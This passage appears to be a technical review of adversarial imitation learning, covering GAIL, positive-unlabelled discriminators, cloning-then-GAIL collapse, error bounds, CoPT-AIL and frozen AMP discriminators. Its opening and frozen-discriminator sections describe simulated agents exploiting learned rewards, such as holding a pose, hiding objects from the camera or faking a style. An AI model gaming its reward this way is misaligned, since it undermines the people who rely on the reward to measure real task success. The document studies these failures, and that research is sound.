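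Agents exploited the reward network on all three tasks. On a walking task, an agent earned a high reward by holding a walking pose without moving. An agent that was supposed to lift a toy banana dropped it but kept collecting reward because its gripper was outside the camera's view. On a block-stacking task, the agent hid the objects from the camera. The reward network received only images, while the policy received joint positions and speeds, so the agent could still control the arm when the images did not show what was happening.

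A common defence is to train several reward networks and use the lowest prediction. On the walking task this helped at first, but performance soon declined because none of the networks was reliable on the unfamiliar states the agent reached.

GAIL's co-trained discriminator can correct such errors as it retrains, but it labels all of the agent's behaviour as negative, including successful attempts. Xu and Denil argue that this labelling is the underlying cause of the overfitting that TRAIL is designed to reduce. For example, a frame in which the agent has lifted the banana should count as a success, so the discriminator can reject it only by using some irrelevant difference from the expert's frames.

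### Treating the agent's data as a mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples known to be positive and unlabelled examples that may be positive or negative. Here, the expert's frames are the positive examples and the agent's frames are the unlabelled ones, of which a share η is assumed to be positive. The discriminator is therefore trained to separate success from failure rather than expert from agent.

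If someone had labelled the agent's frames as good or bad, the discriminator could minimise the ordinary classification loss

η · E_good[−log D] + (1 − η) · E_bad[−log(1 − D)]

Without labels, nobody can compute the average over bad frames directly. But the average over all of the agent's frames combines the good and bad ones in the proportions η and 1 − η:

E_agent[−log(1 − D)] = η · E_good[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) · E_bad[−log(1 − D)]

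Solving for the bad part, and using the expert's frames in place of the agent's good ones, gives

(1 − η) · E_bad[−log(1 − D)] = E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

The right-hand side needs no labels. However, the left-hand side cannot be negative, whereas the estimate on the right can fall far below zero if a flexible network memorises the expert's frames. Xu and Denil therefore use a corrected loss from earlier work on classification:

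η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

The tolerance β was 0 in all the imitation experiments. When the second term falls below −β, the algorithm takes a gradient step that raises it again by raising D on the agent's frames relative to the expert's.

GAIL also uses −log(1 − D) as its reward, so when β is 0, the correction requires the average reward on the agent's frames to be at least η times the average on the expert's frames. This prevents the discriminator from rejecting everything the agent does.

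For example, suppose half of the agent's frames are good and η is 0.5. A discriminator that has memorised the expert's recordings outputs 0.9 on the expert's frames and 0.1 on all of the agent's. The average reward is 2.30 on the expert's frames, so the agent's average should be at least 1.15, but it is only 0.11. The table shows one way to reach that minimum, with D on the expert's frames held at 0.9.

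| Frames | D before | Reward before | D after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Agent's, good | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Agent's, bad | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The agent now receives 20 times as much reward for behaving like the expert as for failing. Without the correction, the change would raise the loss from −0.99 to 0.05, so training would favour the earlier discriminator, which rejects everything.

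The loss doesn't specify which of the agent's frames should receive the higher scores. Giving every frame the required 1.15 would satisfy the condition equally well, and the agent would again learn nothing. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which frames score higher depends on how the network generalises. Ideally, frames showing a lifted object resemble the expert's frames more than failures do. The derivation also assumes that the agent's good frames follow the same distribution as the expert's, and a systematic visual difference between the two violates that assumption.

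### What the experiments found

Xu and Denil tested the method on the walking, lifting and stacking tasks, with five training runs for each method. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. The baselines were the original GAIL and GAIL with heavy image augmentation. They also tried the positive-unlabelled loss without the correction. The table compares the augmented GAIL with the corrected method. The last two columns describe the results in words because the original paper gives them as learning curves.

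| Task | Demonstrations | Assumed share η | GAIL with augmentation | Positive-unlabelled, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 50 | 0.25 | Near the expert | Near the expert |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | Slower, with a lower peak | Near the expert |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | Overfits from 10 million steps | Well above GAIL, below the best possible |

GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start on the lifting task and learned nothing. To see why the corrected method did better, Xu and Denil tracked both discriminators' classifications during training on that task. Both correctly rejected recorded failures. But as training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer held-out expert demonstrations as successes, while the corrected one continued to accept all of them. The corrected discriminator also accepted more of the agent's attempts as the agent improved.

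In the 2020 conference version of the paper, Xu and Denil report that the method does not entirely eliminate overfitting and that its performance on the manipulation tasks eventually levels off and declines. They suspect this happens because the method was designed for a fixed dataset, whereas the agent's data keep changing.

The same idea worked better when applied to the fixed reward. A co-trained discriminator learns where the reward network is reliable, using the states with reward labels as positive examples and the agent's states as the unlabelled mixture. The agent receives the predicted reward where the discriminator's output D is above 0.5, and zero elsewhere. When the gripper left the camera's view, the reward dropped to zero. Agents trained this way did about as well on lifting as agents trained on the true reward, and reached optimal performance on stacking.

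A gate trained as in GAIL, with all of the agent's states as negatives, was much less useful. On lifting, agents trained with it did about as badly as agents trained on the fixed reward alone. The fixed reward failed because it was far too high for what the agents did, and the gated reward failed because it was far too low. The agents' final scores alone would not distinguish these two failures.

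Xu and Denil also changed the shape of the distractor objects, from 5 cm cubes in the training recordings to 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks in the agent's environment. People can easily overlook this difference, but a discriminator can use it to tell which source every frame came from. The positive-unlabelled methods again did better than their counterparts, and the gated fixed reward remained close to optimal. As on Lunar Lander, the fixed reward worked best when a second network, updated on the agent's behaviour, limited where the reward applied.

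### When the assumed share is wrong

In the example above, η matched the agent's true share of good frames. If η were 0.1 instead, the required average reward would be only 0.23. Raising D to 0.30 on the good frames would be enough to reach it, so the discriminator could still classify all of them as failures. If η were 0.9, the required average would be 2.07. Even if the agent's good frames received as much reward as the expert's, its bad frames would have to receive 1.84 each, which corresponds to a D of 0.84.

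In the lifting experiments, the discriminator classified both expert demonstrations and failures as failures when η was low, and both as successes when η was high. With η at 0.5, it classified both correctly, and the resulting policy was the best.

No constant η can be right throughout training, because an untrained agent produces almost no good frames and a competent one produces many. At η = 0.5, the correction initially forces the discriminator to reward an agent that does nothing well. Xu and Denil nevertheless kept η fixed and chose it for each task by trial. They note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and leave a principled way of choosing it to future work. This makes the method harder to apply without a true reward or a set of known failures for comparing settings.

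Results may be less sensitive to η when the unlabelled data do not change. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) trains a positive-unlabelled discriminator on a fixed collection of recordings and reports that the results are not sensitive to the assumed η. Positive-unlabelled learning can also address mistakes in the demonstrations. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad examples, so the agent need not imitate the bad ones.

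### Spurious features in recent work

Ovinnikov and Buhmann, in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, observe that adversarial imitation tends to learn spurious correlations in the expert's data, and propose a training penalty to prevent this. For images, *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) looks for features that stay the same when the expert's and the agent's surroundings differ, and *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) tries to make adversarial imitation from videos robust to visual changes. Researchers evidently still consider visual differences an obstacle, but these papers do not establish how often current discriminators fail because of them.

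*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a failure in more detail, though its discriminator receives states and actions instead of images. The task is Klask, a table-top game in which players hit a ball with pegs. GAIL trained stably, with a discriminator accuracy of 55–60% and a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of random guessing. By these measures the agent was hard to tell from the expert, yet it played poorly. In tests, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Staying close to the ball is relevant to the game, and the expert's own reward had included it, but it is not enough to play well. The discriminator may also have distinguished the agent from the expert by the size of their actions.

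A discriminator can therefore rely on a relevant feature and still provide a poor reward. Its accuracy does not reveal this, because accuracy near 50% can mean either that the agent has matched the expert or that the discriminator fails to detect important differences between them. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher's recordings, likewise warns that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge. In its main experiments, the discriminator receives the robot's joint positions at a single moment, so it cannot evaluate how the robot moves between positions.

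## Starting from a cloned policy and ending below it

GAIL's discriminator gives the least guidance early in training, when the agent behaves nothing like the expert. One possible remedy is to clone the expert first and then improve the clone with GAIL. Ho and Ermon suggested this in the original GAIL paper but did not report results. When other researchers tried it, the clone usually got worse as soon as GAIL began, and in some tasks it never recovered.

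### What happened to the clones

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, compared the two-stage recipe with each of its parts on five simulated robots and a driving game. The table gives average returns under each task's true reward. The robot results are averaged over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. The "Annealed" column shows their own method, described below.

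| Task | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL from scratch | Cloning, then GAIL | Annealed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −327 | 2967 | 2733 | 1238 | 3942 | 4067 |
| HalfCheetah | −923 | −389 | 4547 | 3808 | 4558 | 4501 |
| Hopper | 15 | 1776 | 3036 | 14 | 3554 | 3593 |
| Reacher | −137 | −87 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 789 | 6718 | 712 | 6800 | 6513 |
| Car Racing | −75 | 695 | 420 | 595 | 733 | 740 |

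On four of the five robots, cloning followed by GAIL scored lower than GAIL from scratch. On Ant and Hopper it also scored much lower than the clone it started from, and the final Hopper policy was no better than a random one. The small drop on Walker2d could be chance, since the standard deviations are above 500. Cloning was at a slight disadvantage in these comparisons because it trained on 70% of the demonstrations, with the rest held back for validation.

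Car Racing is different because the agent sees images and GAIL trained from scratch did worse than cloning. Jena and colleagues attribute GAIL's weaker result to the difficulty of learning image features from a noisy reward. They add that most of the driving needs little planning, which suits cloning. Starting from the clone helped GAIL, but it still scored about 100 points below the clone, with a standard deviation of 263.

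In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, performance fell to zero after the switch from cloning to GAIL and stayed there. A search algorithm supplied 200 to 500 demonstrations, depending on the size of the grid. The discriminator's reward could be positive or negative, which was meant to avoid a bias towards long or short episodes.

Orsini and colleagues found a milder effect in their large comparison. Their cloned policies usually deteriorated quickly once adversarial training began, and the overall gain from cloning was very small in most tasks. Their score averages performance over all of training, which should favour an agent with a good start, so the head start can't have lasted long. They also used the 95th percentile, which would hide runs that collapsed.

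### How a good start is lost

The usual explanation is that an untrained discriminator gives arbitrary rewards. Suppose it outputs 0.48 for the expert's action in some state and 0.52 for a slightly different action. GAIL's formula turns these into rewards of 0.65 and 0.73, so the reinforcement learning algorithm makes the second action more likely. Such changes do little harm to a random policy. But a cloned policy already takes roughly the expert's actions, so most changes move it away from the expert, and small deviations lead to states that the demonstrations do not cover. By the time the discriminator gives useful rewards, the policy may be no closer to the expert than an untrained one.

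An untrained critic makes this worse. The critic is a network that estimates future return, and many reinforcement learning algorithms use it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Until the critic is trained, its errors also push the policy in arbitrary directions. Orsini and colleagues blame both the discriminator and the critic for the deterioration they observed.

However, an untrained discriminator cannot explain the results in the table. To make the comparison fairer, Jena and colleagues warm-started the discriminator by training it to separate the expert's trajectories from the clone's before GAIL began, and the policies still got worse.

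Their explanation comes from research on supervised learning, where a network first trained on part of a dataset sometimes generalises worse than one trained on all of it from the start. This might explain a slightly lower final score, but hardly a fall to the level of a random policy. The critic is a more plausible cause. In their implementation it shared its hidden layers with the policy, so its early errors could have changed the cloned policy directly. Alternatively, the discriminator may have become too accurate and given the agent a flat reward. They did not test these explanations separately.

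None of these runs demonstrates exploitation, because the published scores measure only the true return, not the learned reward. Exploitation is unlikely on Hopper. An agent that exploited GAIL's positive reward would learn to stay upright, as Kostrikov and colleagues' agents did when given a constant reward. But an agent with a return of 14 falls almost immediately, so it loses the learned reward as well as the true one.

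### Keeping the cloning loss in place

Jena and colleagues propose training on both objectives at once and withdrawing the cloning loss gradually. At iteration t, the policy minimises

α_t · L_cloning + (1 − α_t) · L_GAIL, where α_t = 0.933^t

The weight on cloning halves every 10 iterations, so it is 0.5 after 10 iterations and 0.03 after 50. Early in training, the policy mostly copies the expert, which gives the discriminator better behaviour to learn from. Later, the method is almost identical to GAIL.

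The two losses fit together because cloning can be rewritten as a form of reinforcement learning:

L_cloning = −Σ p_E · log π = −Σ p_agent · (p_E / p_agent) · log π

The second form is an average over the agent's own behaviour. The ratio p_E / p_agent replaces the reinforcement learning advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The best discriminator's reward, log(1 + p_E / p_agent), depends on the same ratio. The cloning loss introduces this ratio through the demonstrations, so it needs no discriminator.

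The annealed method matched or beat the other methods in the table on every task, though its lead over GAIL from scratch was negligible on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Gradually reducing the weight on cloning also mattered. In tests with a single demonstration, agents with a higher constant weight learned faster but ended with lower returns.

In another experiment, the weight was fixed at 0.5 and the discriminator was never trained. The agents still ended above pure cloning and learned faster than GAIL. So arbitrary rewards do not have to ruin a policy that keeps training on the demonstrations. The two-stage recipe drops the cloning loss just when the adversarial reward is least reliable.

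### What the error bounds assume

These failures seem to conflict with theory, which favours GAIL on long tasks. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derived upper limits on the gap between the expert's expected return and the imitator's. The limits depend on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter once later rewards are discounted. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, then

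cloning: gap ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε_clone / (1 − γ)²

GAIL: gap ≤ constant · √ε_GAIL / (1 − γ)

Here ε_clone measures how much the clone's action probabilities differ from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. ε_GAIL is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. If these errors stay the same and γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the limit for cloning grows a hundredfold and the limit for GAIL grows tenfold.

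GAIL's bound is linear in the horizon because the return is a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure, so policies with similar occupancy measures have similar returns. A small cloning error on the expert's states does not guarantee that the occupancy measures are similar.

Xu and colleagues show with a three-state example that cloning's quadratic dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that yields +1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that yields −1 at every step. The expert always takes the first. The agent is in the starting state only once, so that state has 1% of the weight in the occupancy measure at γ = 0.99. A clone with an average error rate of 0.1% could therefore choose wrongly 10% of the time at the start and lose 20% of the expert's return.

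The two limits do not imply that GAIL will do better, as Xu and colleagues themselves point out. Ordinary supervised learning reduces ε_clone directly. ε_GAIL is small only if the alternating game has succeeded, which is exactly what is in doubt. Their more detailed limit for GAIL makes the assumptions visible:

gap ≤ (‖r‖_D / (1 − γ)) · (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

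The optimisation error is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available one. The theorem does not bound this error, and Xu and colleagues leave the behaviour of gradient-based training to future work. If a run destroys its cloned policy and never recovers, the error is large and the favourable dependence on the horizon does not help.

The factor ‖r‖_D measures how hard it is to build the task's true reward out of the functions the discriminator can represent. The theorem assumes that some weighted sum of those functions equals the true reward. A discriminator that could only output constants could not distinguish the agent from the expert, however badly the agent performed. A more flexible discriminator meets the assumption more easily but increases the estimation error, because it can fit accidental details of the demonstrations, including spurious features. In the paper's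 experiments, a moderate penalty on the discriminator's gradients worked better than a strong penalty or none.

The amount of data matters too. For deterministic policies, cloning's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of recorded state-action pairs, while part of GAIL's estimation error shrinks only as 1/√m. With enough demonstrations, cloning can therefore have the smaller limit even on a long task. In tests on three simulated robots, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew when there were only three demonstrations, but it was competitive when there were many. The humanoid results in the original GAIL paper follow a similar pattern. GAIL's lead there was largest with few demonstrations, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes.

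### Starting the reward from the clone

Six years later, two of the three researchers behind these bounds returned to the problem of initialisation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that pretraining the policy is of little use unless the reward is pretrained too. Their method, CoPT-AIL, obtains both from one run of behavioural cloning:

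1. Clone the expert to obtain a policy π_BC, and use it as the agent's first policy.
2. Copy the clone into a separate reward network, so that the first reward is r₁(s, a) = log π_BC(a | s).
3. Update the policy to increase its return under the current reward, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.
4. Update the reward to favour the demonstrations over the new policy as strongly as possible, and return to step 3.

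The first reward is higher for actions to which the cloned policy assigns higher probability. It is fitted to expert data alone, but it counts as warm-started because it changes throughout adversarial training.

The justification relies on reward shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing which policies are best. Take any function Φ of the state and define

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − Φ(s) + E[Φ(s′)]

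where s′ is the next state. Each step subtracts Φ for the state the agent leaves and adds the expected Φ for the state it enters. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, the expected return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore unchanged.

Xu and colleagues assume that the expert maximises the true reward r* plus a bonus for random choices. Such an expert chooses actions with probability

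π_E(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the expert's expected future return from state s, bonus included, and Q(s, a) is the corresponding value of taking action a there. Q is also the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, Q(s, a) = r*(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. Taking logarithms and substituting gives

log π_E(a | s) = r*(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)]

This is the shaping formula with V as Φ, so the expert's log-probability ranks policies exactly as the unknown true reward does. The clone's log-probability approximates the expert's. Xu and colleagues argue that compounding errors do little harm here because they arise when a policy acts over many steps, whereas the reward evaluates one action at a time.

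That argument holds near the expert's data. When the car drifts, the reward would also have to evaluate actions on the verge, where the clone has had no training. The theorem accounts for this with a constant C, the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If the clone can reach a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

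The theorem covers tasks with |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of H steps. After K rounds with N demonstrations, and apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the average gap to the expert is at most

C|S||A|H² / (KN) + √(|S||A|H² / N) + √(|S||A|H⁴ / (KN))

For comparison, the known limit for adversarial imitation without any pretraining is

√(|S||A|H² / K) + √(|S||A|H³ / N) + √(H⁴ / K)

With enough demonstrations, the first limit is smaller, and the advantage is greatest while K is still small. The first term in CoPT-AIL's limit is the reward error, which is how inaccurately the initial reward measures the difference between the expert and the first policy.

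When only the policy is pretrained, this error is small even if the initial reward is random, because a good clone earns nearly as much as the expert under any reward between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that a random initial reward leaves the error large, but the mathematics does not really support that. A standard calculation bounds the error by about H²√(|S||A| / N) / K, which is no larger than the third term in CoPT-AIL's bound. The theorem therefore shows an advantage over adversarial imitation without pretraining, but not over pretraining the policy alone. The analysis also replaces the initial reward completely after one policy update. In practice, a neural network changes gradually, so its initial values could matter for longer.

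The experiments are better evidence for pretraining the reward. Xu and colleagues used eight simulated control tasks with demonstrations from trained agents, and ran each method three times. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier adversarial methods on all eight tasks. On four of them (Cartpole Swingup, Hopper Hop, Hopper Stand and Finger Spin), it came close to the expert with much less interaction with the environment.

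The CoPT-AIL paper also compares the full method with two reduced versions, one that pretrains only the policy and one that pretrains nothing. Pretraining only the policy gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining, and training became unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Pretraining both policy and reward gave faster and steadier learning on all eight tasks, most clearly on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The two versions with a cloned policy start from different rewards, so the comparison supports the view that a poor initial reward cancels the benefit of a good cloned policy, but it does not show that the policy exploited that reward.

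Jena, Liu and Sycara had also pretrained the reward, yet their clones collapsed. One difference is that they trained a classifier to separate the clone from the expert. When the clone makes recognisable mistakes, such a classifier can reject nearly everything the clone does, leaving it without guidance. The clone's log-probability, by contrast, still distinguishes likely from unlikely actions. However, the two studies used different algorithms and tasks, so this may not be the main reason their results differed.

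Xu and colleagues describe two methods that warm-started a reward from offline data before CoPT-AIL. A 2023 method by Watson, Huang and Heess starts with a reward under which the cloned policy is optimal, and OLLIE, from 2024, uses additional recordings to approximate GAIL's reward in advance. Xu and colleagues tested OLLIE without additional recordings because the other methods in their experiments had only expert demonstrations. All three methods continue to update the reward, so their results do not show whether it could safely be frozen. With discrete actions, a log-probability is never positive, so using a frozen one as the reward would also reintroduce termination bias in tasks with variable episode length.

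### Human demonstrations

Most of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations by trained agents or other programs. Orsini and colleagues tested whether these substitute well for human demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand. Each task had one set of demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent and another from a human operator. The table gives the agents' final performance across about 25,000 configurations per dataset, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

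| Task | Demonstrator | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Trained agent | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Door | Human | 0.25 | 0.83 | 3.73 |
| Hammer | Trained agent | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Hammer | Human | 0.46 | 1.15 | 5.55 |

With human demonstrations, fewer configurations came close to the demonstrator, even though the humans had scored much lower than the trained agents and were easier to match. The best agents scored several times as much as the humans, perhaps partly because the task's reward did not quite measure what the humans were trying to do. For example, the reward was highest when the door was fully open, but a human might stop slightly earlier. An agent can therefore earn a high true reward here without closely imitating its demonstrator.

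The human demonstrators could end a recording when they considered the task complete, but every episode of the agent lasted exactly 200 steps, so the agent could not fully match their occupancy measure. People also pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. Some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures.

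These differences changed which design choices worked best. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation worked better with human data, which is consistent with the discriminator overfitting to the quirks of one person's movements. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input, was among the best regularisers on every task without human data, but the positive-unlabelled loss did better on the two tasks with it. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped with human data, perhaps because the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed.

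GAIL's reward formula did better than the neutral one on human data but worse on data from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, has a maximum. The divergence that corresponds to the neutral formula becomes infinite if the agent visits even one state that the expert never visits, and with human data the agent may be unable to avoid such states.

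Orsini and colleagues tested cloning as a starting point for adversarial training, so their results don't show whether a clone would have beaten the finished agents on human data. The Lunar Lander experiments, which used human demonstrations, provide more direct evidence. When only a successful landing ended the episode, GAIL scored far below cloning's score in the default game. The adversarial agents partly hovered, which GAIL's formula rewards in that version, so exploitation is a much better explanation there than on Hopper.

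### A discriminator pretrained on game players

*Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2023) presents a method for testing video games that combines human data with a pretrained discriminator. The method aims for an agent that plays new levels in the variety of styles found among real players. The test game is a turn-based shooter in which the player controls three heroes. The researchers recorded 25 people and kept only seven totals for each level, such as shots, stabs and heals. Cloning was not possible with these data because it requires the action taken in each state.

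The discriminator receives the seven totals at the end of an episode and estimates whether they came from a person. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues pretrain it on the players' totals and on synthetic negative examples, because an agent trained on a random reward may learn to play nothing like a person. The discriminator then easily recognises the agent, which never finds behaviour that gets a high reward and may not recover. This agent did not start from a cloned policy, but a cloned policy can be lost in much the same way.

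The pretrained discriminator was deliberately made lenient. Its formula contains an estimate of how often the agent produces a given set of totals. During pretraining, a constant of 0.3 replaced this estimate, which reduced the difference in reward between good and bad play. The table compares versions of the method by the average distance between the agents' totals and the players', so lower values are better.

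| Version | Training levels | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient pretraining, occasional updates | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| No pretraining | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Pretraining without the lenient constant | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Pretraining, with an update at every step | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Pretraining, no updates afterwards | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Fixed, hand-written distance as the reward | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Pretraining helped only when it was lenient. Stricter pretraining did slightly worse than no pretraining on the training levels and clearly worse on the new one. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

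Even the best version only partly matched the players. On the training levels its average totals were close to theirs, but it won 66% of its games, compared with their 89%. Its heroes also lost 55% of their health, while the players' lost 31%. The discriminator could not penalise these differences directly because neither wins nor health was among its inputs.

The agent whose discriminator was frozen after pretraining performed worst on the training levels, behind both the agent without pretraining and the one with a hand-written reward. Its largest deviations were in how often the heroes shot and stabbed, including shots strengthened by a special ability. The agent may have found totals that the frozen discriminator misclassified as human, or it may simply have failed to learn from its reward. The published distances can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include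 the learned reward. They do show that pretraining the discriminator improved results when it was updated afterwards, but worsened them when it was frozen.

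## Reusing a frozen discriminator from a finished adversarial run

Experiments with simulated human characters provide stronger evidence that agents exploit a frozen discriminator. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the discriminator from a finished run of Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), froze it, and trained a new policy on it for the same task, a setup they call AMP-Frozen. The new policies often earned high discriminator scores with unnatural movements, and most failed to reproduce the recorded style.

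### How AMP rewards a style of movement

AMP trains a physically simulated character to do a task in the style of recorded motion, such as walking to a target like a zombie. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, compute the character's reward as a weighted sum:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

The task reward is a hand-written formula, such as one that rises as the character approaches the target. The style reward comes from a discriminator. Each reward has a weight of 0.5 in the task experiments.

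Motion recordings show how a body moved but not which motor commands would make the character move that way, so the discriminator has no expert actions to compare. It instead receives two consecutive states, described by the character's velocity, the rotations and velocities of its joints, and the positions of its hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, such as where the target is.

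Peng and colleagues also replaced GAIL's objective, because its gradients become very weak once the discriminator is confident. They train the discriminator by least squares to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the agent's:

min over D: E_recorded[(D − 1)²] + E_agent[(D + 1)²]

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 0 at D = −1, 0.75 at D = 0 and 1 at D = 1, and it falls again above that. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best discriminator,

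D = (p_E − p_agent) / (p_E + p_agent)

where the two probabilities now refer to pairs of consecutive states. When the agent matches the recordings, D is 0 everywhere and every recorded movement earns 0.75.

Two additions make training more stable. A gradient penalty discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output around the recorded motion, and in Peng and colleagues' tests it mattered more than any other component. A replay buffer keeps 100,000 of the agent's past transitions so that the discriminator does not overfit to the latest batch.

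With these additions, AMP imitated most single clips closely, including cartwheels and spin kicks. But even with a co-trained discriminator, an agent can learn behavior that doesn't reproduce the clip. A character learning a front flip instead shuffled forwards to avoid falling. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the discriminator's inputs, a character learning to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

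Each new policy normally needs a newly trained discriminator, and training one requires the original recordings. Peng and colleagues thought a trained discriminator should in principle be reusable, since it receives no information about the task. But they warned that it might be less suitable for other tasks, because its negative examples come from agents trained on a particular one.

### The AMP-Frozen experiment

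Mu and colleagues avoided the problem of transfer between tasks by keeping the task the same:

1. Train a policy and a discriminator together with AMP.
2. Freeze the discriminator and set the policy aside.
3. Train a new policy on the same task, with the frozen discriminator supplying the style reward.

Since only the policy changes, this should be the easiest case for reuse.

The first part of the benchmark asks a character to walk to a target in one of 12 styles from 100STYLE, a dataset of more than 20 hours of stylised human motion. Style accuracy is how reliably a separate classifier, trained on this dataset, recognises the intended style in the character's motion. The task return lies between 0 and 1. The table also includes the standard deviation of the frozen discriminator's style accuracy.

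| Style | Return, AMP | Return, AMP-Frozen | Style accuracy, AMP | Style accuracy, AMP-Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroPlane | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.981 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Chicken | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.973 | 0.306 ± 0.530 |
| CrossOver | 0.866 | 0.470 | 0.994 | 0.320 ± 0.554 |
| Dinosaur | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.998 | 0.004 ± 0.006 |
| FlickLegs | 0.881 | 0.580 | 0.983 | 0.009 ± 0.011 |
| HandsBetweenLegs | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.690 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
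| HighKnees | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.988 | 0.012 ± 0.017 |
| Neutral | 0.873 | 0.755 | 0.991 | 0.426 ± 0.478 |
| Skip | 0.875 | 0.512 | 0.985 | 0.425 ± 0.479 |
| Spin | 0.871 | 0.874 | 0.990 | 0.006 ± 0.010 |
| Superman | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.998 | 0.304 ± 0.492 |
| Zombie | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.973 | 0.649 ± 0.563 |
| **Average** | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.962 | 0.205 |

Freezing the discriminator reduced average return by about a tenth and style accuracy by nearly four fifths. Accuracy was close to zero in six styles, but in five of them the return stayed within 0.03 of ordinary AMP's. These characters reached the target without following the style, so the failure would not have been visible from the task return alone.

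Results also varied widely between runs. Mu and colleagues give the number of runs only for their single-clip tests, which used three, but the figures here are also consistent with three. With three runs, Chicken's mean of 0.306 and standard deviation of 0.530 are possible only if one run scored about 0.92 and the other two scored zero. CrossOver shows the same pattern, while for Zombie two runs succeeded and one failed. So new policies did occasionally learn the right style from a frozen discriminator. The runs may have differed because of the discriminators, if each run had its own, or because of how each new policy changed during training.

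### Tasks without a style label

The second part covers four tasks, scores agents by task return, and adds agents trained on the task reward alone. In steering, the character must move in one direction at a set speed while facing a possibly different direction. In dodgeball, it has less than half a second to avoid a ball. The target-speed task requires speeds between 1.2 and 6.8 metres per second. The discriminator for the target-speed task was trained on three short clips of walking, jogging and running, and those for the other tasks were trained on recordings of running.

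| Task | No motion reward | AMP | AMP-Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.243 |
| Target location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.101 |
| Dodgeball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.204 |
| Target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.158 |

Here the frozen discriminator damaged task performance. Half of the steering reward is for facing the right way, and a character facing a random direction would get about 0.16 from that half alone. The AMP-Frozen agents scored 0.243, only slightly better than this, while agents without any motion reward scored 0.901. Ordinary AMP also lowered the steering score, but by much less. Unlike the style results, these failures were consistent, with standard deviations of at most 0.021.

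The dodgeball task is weak evidence about freezing the discriminator because all three methods did poorly on it. The discriminator also came from an AMP run whose policy had not learned to dodge.

### Imitating single clips

In the third part, the agent imitates one short recording and receives only the style reward. Mu and colleagues align the agent's motion with the recording in time, so that moving slightly faster or slower does not count as an error, and then measure the error in body and joint positions, where lower is better.

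| Clip | AMP | AMP-Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Run | 0.088 | 0.129 |
| Spin kick | 0.049 | 0.324 |
| Cartwheel | 0.043 | 0.419 |
| Backflip | 0.058 | 0.272 |
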